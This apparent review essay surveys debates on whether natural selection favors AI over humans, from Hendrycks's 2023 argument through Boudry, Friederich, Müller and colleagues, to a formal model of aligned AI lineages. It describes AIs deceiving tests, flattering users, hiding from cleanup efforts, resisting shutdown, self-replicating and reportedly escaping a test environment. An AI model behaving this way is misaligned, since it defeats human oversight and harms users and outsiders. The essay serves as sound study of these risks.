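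Suppose, with invented figures, that both agents earn $100 a quarter. Once in ten quarters, each can steal a trade secret worth $50, with a 10% risk of a $200 fine. Only the less constrained agent steals, gaining an average of $30 per theft, so it earns 3% more per quarter. If each type of agent multiplies in proportion to its earnings, the less constrained type grows from 1% of the population to half in 156 quarters, or 39 years.

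Other companies may help the disposition spread without knowing it, because they can see that an agent meets its targets but may not see how. Hendrycks expects people to copy agents that use harmful or illegal methods as long as nobody detects the methods. But copying spreads the disposition only if the copy includes the cause of the success. If the advantage comes from a private instruction that one company typed in, a rival that buys the same model won't get it. For the disposition to spread, either it has to be part of the model or the companies that give such instructions have to grow faster than the others.

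The advantage also depends on the police and the courts. If the chance of getting caught rises from 10% to 25%, the theft gains nothing on average. If the chance is actually 40% and the agent still believes it is 10%, the agent loses an average of $30 per theft and the law-abiding type spreads instead. More options help only an agent that chooses well among them, so the mechanism is most convincing for capable agents in areas where crimes are profitable and hard to detect.

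Companies would also have to supervise their AIs less closely. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a popular version of his argument for *TIME*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a chief executive whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails. The assistant does so well that the executive gives it control of the inbox and then the bank accounts. After months without an error, the executive checks less often and sets broader goals, such as designing the next product. Companies that use AI more cautiously fall behind, and eventually the executive is in charge only in name.

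### Generation speed and AIs that build AIs

The 39 years in the example assume one round of selection per quarter. With one round a day, the same change would take about five months. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations is what matters in evolution, and biologists have observed meaningful changes in fruit flies in fewer than ten generations. He imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. A thousand changes an hour would allow about 700 million generations in 80 years.

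A round of selection happens only when something tests the new version of a program and its success affects how many copies exist. If an agent spreads because its owner made more money this quarter, a thousand edits an hour give selection more variants to work with, but each round still takes a quarter. Selection can run as fast as Hendrycks imagines only if machines test the new versions as well as write them.

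Hendrycks argues that once AIs run the development of new systems, people will have less influence over the next generation's goals. He expects the systems least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and to drift furthest from what those programmers intended. An AI designing its successors to share its goals could slow the drift with the error correction that Shulman described for space probes, but this would help people only if those goals were already good.

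Hendrycks also describes an extreme outcome that he calls fitness convergence. Some AIs that can edit their own values might choose to value their own spread directly. He thinks the rest would probably lose to them, because caring about anything else uses up resources, and competition would eventually eliminate every other value. Carlsmith thinks a population might come to consist of Locusts through similar small steps. Shulman's answer to Hanson applies here too, since an agent that can postpone acting on its other values gives up little by keeping them.

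### Are AIs fitter than humans?

Hendrycks supports his claim that natural selection favors AIs over humans by listing ways machines could surpass people. Computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, and an AI thinking a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. People can maintain perhaps 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI might maintain millions. An AI can also copy itself exactly, whereas a new human takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of upbringing, and inherits only half of each parent's genes.

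Most of these are comparisons of ability, which matters to selection only if it leads to more copies. In his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks warns against confusing ability with fitness. He points out that sea sponges are neither quick nor clever, yet they have survived for hundreds of millions of years.

AIs would probably multiply, because people pay to run systems that work well. But even if they multiply much faster than humans, the number of humans wouldn't necessarily fall. A worker who loses a job to a program is still alive and may own shares in the company that runs it. Humans would decline only if AIs took something people need, such as land, energy or political protection. As in Bostrom's 2004 paper, humans' share could shrink without humans going extinct.

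Some technologists would welcome being replaced by AIs. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds it beautiful that humanity is a small part of a larger development toward complexity. Hendrycks answers that evolution does not tend to produce what is good, even for the winners, since AIs locked in endless arms races might suffer too. He adds that anyone who hopes to fill the universe with digital minds should still prefer caution when a disaster could destroy everything, because a year's delay would put at most a few galaxies out of reach.

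### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Natural selection doesn't always favor selfish animals. Vampire bats share blood with hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. Hendrycks therefore goes through the main explanations for altruism and cooperation and argues that none of them would make AIs treat humans well.

**Reciprocity.** An animal may help another because it expects a favor in return, or because a good reputation brings help from others. Hendrycks thinks advanced AIs would soon gain nothing from such exchanges with people, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens, and he says the same about trade in his slides. Comparative advantage weakens this claim, but the gain from trade may be too small to justify dealing with someone a million times slower. A more serious problem is that people currently own the computers. As long as they do,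 they can offer to keep an AI running and threaten to shut it down. Reciprocity would fail only after people had lost that control, so its failure can't explain how they lose it.

**Kin selection.** A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same gene. The condition is

r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the help has to be worth more than twice what it costs. The paper states this condition backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than r when it should be smaller, although Hendrycks has it the right way round in his slides. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, because r between a human and an AI is practically zero.

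Hendrycks also argues that kin selection would make AIs favor one another over humans. This is true of copies of the same AI, whose relatedness (r) is 1, but two agents from rival developers might have no more reason to help each other than to help a human. Kin selection would then lead to something like Hanson's clans, each loyal to itself, rather than to cooperation among all AIs.

**Group selection.** Groups whose members make sacrifices for each other may defeat groups whose members don't. Hendrycks answers that a group of AIs would do better without humans unless the humans contributed something, and that loyalty within a group often comes with hostility to outsiders, as among chimpanzees. A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI and Evolution* argues that this underrates group selection. Selfish AIs outcompete the altruists they deal with, but altruists that can recognize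 one another can exclude them, and the altruists' group may then win. This is a good objection to the claim that selection favors selfishness among AIs, but it doesn't show that altruistic AIs would include humans in their group. A group that spent resources on humans would still be at a disadvantage against an equally cooperative group that didn't, unless humans could reward the group that helped them or exclude the one that didn't.

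Hendrycks considers the objection that smarter AIs might become more moral. He replies that relying on this requires believing three things: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths would be good for humans if AIs acted on them, and that AIs would act on them. Someone who is 70% confident of each, given the ones before it, should be only 34% confident of all three. The second is not obvious, because an AI that wanted to maximize total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. An AI that followed Kant's ethics would not kill us or lie to us, but it might do little to help us live well.

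This part of the argument is sound but incomplete. An AI doesn't have to discover moral truths to treat people well, because developers could train it to. None of the four explanations covers this possibility, since they all concern altruism that arises without anyone arranging it. Hendrycks discusses deliberate arrangements next.

### The remedies and their limits

Hendrycks expects every remedy to have flaws, so he recommends combining several, like slices of Swiss cheese stacked so that a hole in one lies over a solid part of the next. If three checks each miss one dangerous agent in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one in a thousand gets past all three, but the rate rises to one in ten if the agents that get past one check also get past the others. Selection pushes the rate toward one in ten, because the agents that remain to be copied are the ones that got past every check.

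The first check is the training objective, which is meant to reward an AI for good behavior but often rewards the wrong thing. In 1908, Parisians gave a dog a steak for saving a child from the Seine, and it began pushing children in to rescue them. An AI in a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same three targets for points instead of finishing the race. An objective can also work too well, as when an AI built to be a perfect companion leaves its users unable to cope with real relationships. Hendrycks suggests a simulated "moral parliament" to avoid committing AI to one flawed set of values. If people think utilitarianism has a 40% chance of being right, it gets 40% of the delegates, who bargain with the delegates of other theories.

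No objective can eliminate all deception, however. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests, and an AI that recognized a test could similarly behave well only while being tested. This is Christiano's problem of skillful impostors. Eicher's *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models how repeated testing can establish deceptive beliefs in a population of AI systems.

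Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the AI. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that reviews the actions an agent is considering and blocks immoral ones. Researchers could also study a network's internal workings, or train other networks to inspect it for signs of deception. He has less faith in making AIs honest about their plans, because an AI that sincerely overestimated its own benevolence could pass an honesty test and still be dangerous. People overestimate themselves too. In one survey, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field, and most presumably believed it.

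Even good agents may produce bad results together, partly because of what Hendrycks calls goal subordination. When an AI delegates parts of a task to other AIs, they may pursue their own aims, as departments in large companies do. Competition can also override a goal that everyone shares. Military leaders might believe that autonomous weapons carry a 10% risk of a catastrophic loss of control, but that they are certain to lose the war without them. Both they and their enemies might then take the risk.

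To deal with this, Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's term for a power that keeps the peace. AIs with different goals would join with humans against any agent that tried to dominate the rest, which is how the anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought early humans restrained would-be tyrants. Hendrycks admits that the plan would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, and that a conspiracy of the AIs against people would be catastrophic. He suggests making the AIs depend on humans to spread, but expects selection to eventually favor AIs that escape this dependence. The Leviathan would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, with the added difficulty that its strongest members might not need the people it was meant to protect.

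Hendrycks also calls for regulation like that of aviation, where American officials approve new aircraft designs before use and deaths on commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years. Treaties on nuclear and biological weapons show that rival countries can sometimes agree to limit a danger. He ends by recommending that people support safety research, avoid granting AIs rights for several decades or building AIs that can suffer, and cooperate internationally to end the competition. The last would help most, because it removes the pressure that erodes all the other safeguards. He says much less than Assadi about how rivals could verify compliance.

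### What is formal and what is new

The appendix contains the precise version of Lewontin's conditions, a table of ten things that evolve, from organisms to musical genres, and a table contrasting the evolutionary view with older accounts of AI risk. It has no model or theorem. The paper cites the Price equation but doesn't estimate either of its terms. Hendrycks writes the equation out in his textbook, also without figures for AI. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized the paper for arguing in words when an actual model would have been very useful.

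Hendrycks writes in the appendix that Lewontin's conditions turn AI risk from speculation into "a question of degree". The conditions show that some selection will take place, but not that it will be strong or that it will favor traits that harm people. Yudkowsky's nanodevices met all three conditions and hardly evolved. Hendrycks says that the pressure will be strong if AIs adapt quickly, vary widely and face intense competition. This is reasonable, but without a model the degree remains unmeasured.

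The appendix also explains why the paper doesn't separate natural selection from breeding. Hendrycks counts it as natural selection when a company picks an AI because it will help the company compete, so nearly all commercial AI development qualifies. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian.

Much of the paper's material comes from earlier work. Hendrycks cites Omohundro on self-preservation, Carlsmith on power-seeking and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he takes his account of cooperation from evolutionary biology. He doesn't cite Hanson, Christiano, Bostrom's 2004 paper or the power-seeking theorems, although fitness convergence is close to what Bostrom feared and to what Hanson expected at the frontier. The paper is new in applying these ideas to the AI industry of 2023. Its agents are commercial products that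 may never have had human values, whereas Hanson's and Bostrom's uploads begin with those values and may lose them. Christiano was mainly concerned with what training might produce inside one laboratory, while Hendrycks looks at what happens among companies and countries after training has produced many different systems.

Hendrycks compares dangerous AIs to an invasive species that gradually displaces the natives. He doesn't expect a single AI obsessed with making paperclips to take over, because it would do badly against rivals without that obsession. In his view, some misalignment is inevitable, but a small amount need not be fatal.

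### The restatement in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*

Hendrycks and colleagues included a shorter version of the argument in their 2023 survey of AI risks, presenting it as another way to describe the general trend toward replacing people with machines.

The survey relies more on familiar examples. Social media companies keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold users' attention and drop the rest, so the most addictive ones survive. To show that competition overrides good intentions, Hendrycks and colleagues point to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Former employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, which later decided that it had to sell products too. In his textbook, Hendrycks acknowledges that these companies had not been eliminated for being too cautious. Their staff changed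 course because they expected to fall behind. The Price equation counts such a change within a lineage as transmission rather than selection, even though competition caused it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also ask readers to imagine a new kind of human who doesn't die of old age, thinks and acts 30% faster every year, and can create adult offspring for a few thousand dollars each. After 20 years, these humans would think and act about 190 times as fast as they did at the start. It seems clear that they would eventually have more influence over the future than we would. The comparison leaves out that AIs, unlike these humans, begin as somebody's property.

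They partly concede this. They expect people to choose cooperative AIs at first, and to lose control of selection only after AIs run most processes and deal mainly with each other. The danger then depends on whether people hand over that much control before they can tell which systems deserve it. The textbook goes a little further and grants that being safer than the alternatives may help an AI spread, though merely appearing safer may also help. It suggests either reducing the competition or changing what makes an AI successful, so that the systems that multiply are those that faithfully help people, and they keep the others in check.

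## Is AI bred or wild? The dispute over Hendrycks's premises, 2023 to 2026

The economist Tyler Cowen objected on Marginal Revolution that Hendrycks's 2023 paper had no formal model. By Cowen's account, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen didn't see how a string of verbal arguments could support that figure, and he said evolutionary biology and economics have many models that Hendrycks could have adapted. He wanted any such model to include two simple effects.

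One of Cowen's arguments is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them. Users had already moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because they preferred it. AIs should therefore evolve to please us, at least for a while, and how ruthless they become depends on how ruthless we want our agents to be. Cowen doubted that many people look for ruthless employees or research assistants, though finance might be different. This argument is more reassuring for an agent's owner than for everyone else, because a company might like an agent that is loyal to it and ruthless toward its competitors, such as Hendrycks's agent that steals trade secrets.

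The other effect is that people can give AIs incentives, as employers do when they can't watch everything an employee does. In an invented example, a job brings in $100 if it succeeds. It succeeds 90% of the time if the agent works hard and 50% if it doesn't, and hard work costs the agent the equivalent of $10. On a fixed wage, the agent has no reason to work hard. If it instead pays the owner $70 in advance and keeps whatever the job brings in, it gains an average of $10 by working hard and loses an average of $20 by shirking. An agent that cares only about averages will accept this deal and work hard, but one that dislikes risk will want a safer deal, which gives it less reason to work, so it will shirk somewhat. Cowen added that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would then remove them.

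Cowen limited both effects to the period when people still decide which AIs to copy and can enforce contracts. Even then, such a contract pays for results, so an agent that gets them by stealing earns the same $100.

### Selection by breeders

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich published the fullest reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions don't specify why some variants leave more copies than others. Wolves meet them when those that catch more deer leave more offspring, and spaniels meet them when breeders favor dogs with ears they find cute.

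Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that evolution can occur whether or not anyone chooses the parents, but they think what evolves depends heavily on whether someone does. The evidence that selection tends to produce selfish creatures comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. In their view, Hendrycks uses a definition broad enough to include deliberate selection to show that AIs undergo natural selection, then draws a conclusion that follows only if the selection is blind.

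Dogs are their main example. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperaments and some leave more puppies than others, yet most breeds are meek and obedient because owners usually kill a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it. Breeders who wanted aggressive dogs, such as fighting dogs, were able to produce them.

Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is still thoroughly domesticated by this test. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich also warn that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems for their ability to kill.

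They also use a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations by how closely they resemble textbook natural selection. Most computer viruses spread without mutating, and empires grow without having offspring, so both are marginal cases. AI differs from the textbook case because companies borrow from one another's systems, which mixes their lines of descent, and because engineers make large, planned changes, while mutations in organisms are mostly small and random. Hendrycks doesn't specify whether new variants will come from copying errors or from deliberate experiments.

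Like Yudkowsky's argument about corporations, these points weaken the case for a slow accumulation of new traits. But borrowing can also speed up selection. When one company discovers a profitable trick, its competitors can adopt it without waiting for that company's products to displace their own.

### Hidden selfishness and market pressure

A clever AI might work out what its breeders want and hide any selfishness until they had released it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if AIs became slightly more selfish in each of many generations, without their designers ever noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect this.

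But training might produce influence-seekers by itself, as Christiano argued, and selection would then only have to keep them. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies, skillful impostors became the majority although no policy became more selfish. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they involve no gradual build-up. Their definition of natural selection is too strict, because selection can also work by sorting variants that already exist.

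They then consider whether competition could make companies breed dangerous AIs that nobody wants. Their counterexamples are aviation and nuclear power, two competitive industries that became much safer. Customers, regulators and courts punished carelessness in both industries. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for example, exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards, but nuclear power is now one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced.

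Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is different in two ways. It has so many uses that regulators can't list its main failures in advance, as they can for a nuclear reactor (loss of coolant, for example). Its inner workings are also largely opaque to the engineers who build it. They answer the second point by comparing AI developers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who had no idea how inheritance worked and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but still chose which plants to grow.

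A more important difference is who gets hurt. Airline passengers are on the plane, so they have good reason to prefer a safe airline. If an AI agent deceives a regulator or steals from a competitor, its owner may profit while somebody else is harmed. Customer demand then favors the harmful trait, and only regulation and liability work against it. Boudry and Friederich therefore make a good case that markets will select against AIs that disobey their owners, but a much weaker case that markets will select against AIs that harm outsiders. In a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Boudry similarly argues that countries might want killer robots but not ones that would turn on their makers, a preference that wouldn't protect the robots' targets.

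### How AI could go feral

An animal population goes feral when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems would go feral too if they began copying themselves without human supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time, money and other resources, natural selection could take over. In that case Boudry and Friederich would expect, much as Hendrycks does, that after many generations AIs would seek dominance and fight any attempt to switch them off.

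This could happen through an accidental release, or because someone set up such a contest on purpose. They quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which the military walls off a huge area and lets millions of robots fight for control of a factory. The winners get to program the factory's 3D printers to make the next generation.

Yet they doubt that AIs outside human control would necessarily evolve blindly. People have brought more and more of evolution under deliberate control through farming, medicine and genetic engineering. A superintelligent AI could presumably go further, and would seem to have little reason to leave its own future to a process as clumsy as blind evolution.

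An AI might design its successors with great care, but if it has rivals, it can't decide whose successors will end up with most of the computers. Far-sighted AIs competing with one another would have the same problem as the competing countries in Bostrom's 2004 paper.

Boudry reported in 2025 that he and Friederich had moved toward each other's views. Friederich had become less worried that evolution would make AIs selfish, though he still worried about other dangers, while Boudry had come to take the evolutionary danger more seriously.

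### Bred to please

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, took the domestication argument further in August 2026. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he traces values to the need of living things to maintain themselves. An organism that stops taking in food and repairing its cells dies, so organisms evolved internal signals of what helps or threatens their survival. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Competition for food and mates also produced the desire for dominance.

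Heylighen argues that AI has no such history. Data center staff keep the electricity on without any help from the language model. People select AI for how well it serves their purposes, both when they choose a product and when developers train it on human ratings of its answers. He concludes that we should expect AIs to flatter us and needn't fear that they will want to enslave us. He cites cases in which chatbots encouraged users' delusions and some users became psychotic or killed themselves.

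This weakens the case for domination by AI but supports the broader worry behind it. Users reward answers they like, which aren't always good for them. A trait that harms people can therefore spread because people choose it, even if no AI wants anything and people keep control of AI reproduction.

Sycophancy also makes breeding less reliable. A dog can't persuade its owner that it doesn't bite, but an AI that tells its evaluators what they want to hear can affect their judgment of whether it is safe. Developers can limit the problem by checking answers against facts that don't depend on anyone's approval, though this is easier for arithmetic than for personal advice, such as whether to leave a marriage.

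The reassurance about domination also assumes that AI has only the goals its users give it. Even a goal supplied by a user can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, as with the chess program that can't win if somebody turns it off. Heylighen rejects the general thesis of instrumental convergence, partly because no computer could calculate the value of every possible outcome. But an agent doesn't need to calculate all of them to predict that it can't finish a task once it is switched off.

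### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made the opposing case in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may come soon. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. This is essentially Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral.

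Both breeding and wild evolution already happen on computers. Engineers breed better prompts and programs by generating variants and keeping those that score well. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody sets a goal for their evolution, and it has produced parasites, then parasites of those parasites. Researchers confine the programs to the computers that run the simulation.

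Müller and colleagues think that some current methods are moving from the first scenario toward the second. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite AI agents, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of promising ones to modify further. The agents get better at writing code, including their own. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people still chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right that this is breeding, but the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that people can automate every step except the choice of test.

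Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with dogs mainly because breeders usually select for traits such as milk yield or fur color, which don't affect their ability to control the animal. Developers select AI for intelligence, and more of it may help a system escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become vastly better than any human without becoming harder to control. But he and Friederich had pointed out in 2025 that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and that developers have strong incentives to build AIs that have one. Chess programs are therefore weak evidence about the systems that Müller and colleagues have in mind.

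The two sides also disagree about what happens when control is spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Even if the developer selected for docility, a social media company might select for holding users' attention, and a criminal for skill at hacking. Müller and colleagues consider this closer to ecology than to breeding. Boudry considers it breeding by many people, like the farmers who produced medieval crop varieties, and expects it to produce many kinds of AI rather than a single selfish type. He accepts that the results could be harmful, as cigarettes are, but attributes the harm to the people who wanted them.

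Boudry has the better account of the mechanism here. That matters for the choice of remedy, because laws and penalties can change the incentives of a company or a criminal but have no effect on a program that copies itself without an owner. Still, a hacking tool does much the same harm to its victims whether someone bred it or it evolved on its own.

An evolving system also doesn't have to be clever to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behavior of mammals although it has no mind. An efficient self-copying program could similarly harm people just by using resources they need. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao separate the danger from selfishness in the title of their 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*,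 *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. If the danger doesn't depend on selfishness, examples of unselfish dogs can't rule it out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) lists Ramsey and Tao with Hendrycks among the writers who warn that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways.

### Why partial control can backfire

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control a self-copying system selects for the ability to evade control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 rogue programs are spreading, and 10 of them are good at hiding. A cleanup deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the good hiders, so about 10 ordinary programs and 5 good hiders survive. If the survivors multiply back to 1,000 and pass on their abilities, about a third of the new population is good at hiding. The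 same cleanup now leaves about 175 survivors, 96% of them good at hiding.

Boudry agrees with this part of the argument. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. He thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He argues that loyal AIs would help hunt down the feral ones, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

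The comparison with parasites is only partly reassuring. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, which limits how deadly it can become. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would face a similar limit, but one that could run them itself would not. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he replies that those animals had no allies as clever as humans, whereas domesticated AIs would be on our side. His reassurance therefore depends on those AIs staying loyal and being numerous enough.

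To prevent an ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues want people to keep absolute, centralized control over AI reproduction. Their argument explains why they ask for so much, but the proposal is hard to carry out because people all over the world already have copies of models with published weights.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in the same journal, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered it on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think policy should address the worst case when experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

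They also argue that breeding can go wrong while people are still in control, because developers can test only what a complex AI does and can't read its intentions from its design. Such tests easily miss rare failures. A system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Developers would need about 300,000 tests that resemble its later work to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure in advance.

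Finally, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to make copies there. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but point out that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. But natural selection also requires inherited differences among the copies that affect how fast they spread.

Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also cause deaths. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve an exception. On testing, he repeats that breeders have always judged animals by what they could see. This is true, but missing a rare flaw in a dog is much less risky than missing one in an AI system with millions of users.

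Boudry also denies that language models really deceive anyone. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions, but its genes spread when the trick works. In his view, a language model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools people after its release. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of the market. If customers keep using a chatbot that flatters them, and its developer trains the next version to do the same, successful flattery leads to more flattery, even if the chatbot has no more of a plan than the moth's genes do.

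A reader of the essay thought the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had been erased when OpenAI models recently broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was a failure of containment, but by Boudry and Friederich's definition, the models would have gone feral only if they had kept reproducing without supervision.

Boudry still supports the ban that Müller and colleagues proposed on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. The remaining dispute is mainly about how close AI is to replicating itself that way. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They suggest assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as testing the model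 itself for capability, bias and deception. This would be more useful than further argument about whether AI resembles a dog or a virus, since an AI system might reproduce only with permission in one respect and freely in another.

### How well do developers weed out bad traits?

Boudry argues that developers remain careful breeders under competition, since they hurry to update a chatbot when it encourages suicide or tries to persuade a journalist to leave a spouse. He also cites Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Boudry adds that newer models score better on alignment tests.

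This counts against any claim that competition always favors systems that misbehave. But companies can select only against faults they notice, and the updates Boudry describes follow failures that users could see. Better test scores might mean models behave better or have only got better at passing the tests, and the scores alone don't show which.

Boudry concedes that developers in a race may be tempted to compromise on safety and release dangerous, untested products. That comes close to accepting Hendrycks's first premise, that competition weakens people's efforts to make AI safe. But it doesn't support his second, that selection will favor selfish AIs, because a company in a hurry may release a badly tested system without any selection for selfishness.

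## Models and experiments on selection among AI agents, 2024 to 2026

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao completed the kind of formal model that Cowen had asked for three years earlier. Their model is also relevant to the exchange between Boudry and Müller's group, because it shows how strongly people must favor helpful AI before selection favors it too. In October, Pilgrim and colleagues bred AI agents in two artificial markets, and in one of them the agents developed a trait that nobody had paid for.

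### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao's model has a human population and an AI population, and each affects how fast the other grows. An AI instance is the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a policy, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao assume takes between three months and a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into a human generation.

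In each cycle, an instance can put everything it earns into making more instances, or give up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the first action self-directed and the second aligned. They define alignment by behavior, so an instance can be aligned without caring about anyone. A lineage passes on its aligned share f, the fraction of its instances that take the aligned action.

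Serving people slows a lineage's growth, so selection will eliminate this behavior unless something offsets the disadvantage. In this model, protection against shared failures offsets it. The instances of a lineage use the same weights and infrastructure, so a serious fault or a power shortage can stop all of them at once. Such a shock occurs in a fraction p of cycles. Afterwards, people restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. The targeting accuracy, s, is 1 if people restore only aligned instances and 1/2 if they make no distinction.

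Each instance that people restore leaves h_H offspring, and the lineage's own ability to recover adds h_A offspring for every instance. Because growth compounds, the winning lineage is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Leaving out a constant, that average is

p × log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) × log(1 − fc)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the aligned share that selection favors:

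f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of helping. The second term subtracts the value of help that self-directed instances get anyway. The third subtracts the value of the lineage's ability to recover by itself.

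Suppose shocks hit 5% of cycles, helping reduces earnings by 10%, targeting is perfect and the lineage can't recover without people. Selection then favors an aligned share of 0.05/0.10, or one half. For example, suppose 100 cycles include five shocks, and each restored instance simply survives. A lineage with no aligned instances vanishes at the first shock. A fully aligned lineage loses nothing in the shocks but leaves 10% fewer offspring in each of the other 95 cycles. A half-aligned lineage loses half its instances in every shock but leaves only 5% fewer offspring in each of the other cycles, so it ends up about five times as large as the fully aligned one.

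With 90% accuracy, the favored share in this example falls to 38%, and with 80% it falls to 18%. For a lineage that can't recover by itself, it reaches zero when accuracy is at or below

s_min = [(1 − p)c + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

which is about 74% here. At that level people still restore aligned instances almost three times as often as the others, but the advantage no longer covers the cost of helping. If shocks hit only 1% of cycles, the threshold rises to about 92%, and even perfect targeting supports an aligned share of only 10%.

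In this model, dependence on people isn't enough to make machines kind, although Butler expected it to be. If aligned AI makes people richer and they then support all AI more generously, selfish lineages benefit just as much without giving anything up. Alignment also doesn't survive if lineages become too independent. In the example, once a lineage's own capacity to recover exceeds about 53% of what people provide, selection favors zero alignment even if support is perfectly targeted.

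### How the insurance can lapse

A lineage could become independent by spending its resources on backups instead of on people. If a unit of resources spent on backups protects the lineage more than a unit spent on helping people, selection eliminates alignment abruptly. Population growth can have a similar effect. If people can restore only a limited number of instances, each instance's chance of being restored by them falls as the AI population grows, while its own ability to recover stays the same.

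People might also stop targeting their support, because someone has to find out which AI deserves it, and everybody may benefit from that work. Lo and Zhao treat willingness to do the work as an inherited human trait, and prove that it dies out if those who do the work gain nothing extra. Even if they do gain something, the trait can die out unless enough people have it at the start. Treating willingness as inherited is the least convincing part of the model, since a legislature can fund inspectors without waiting 25 years for a new generation.

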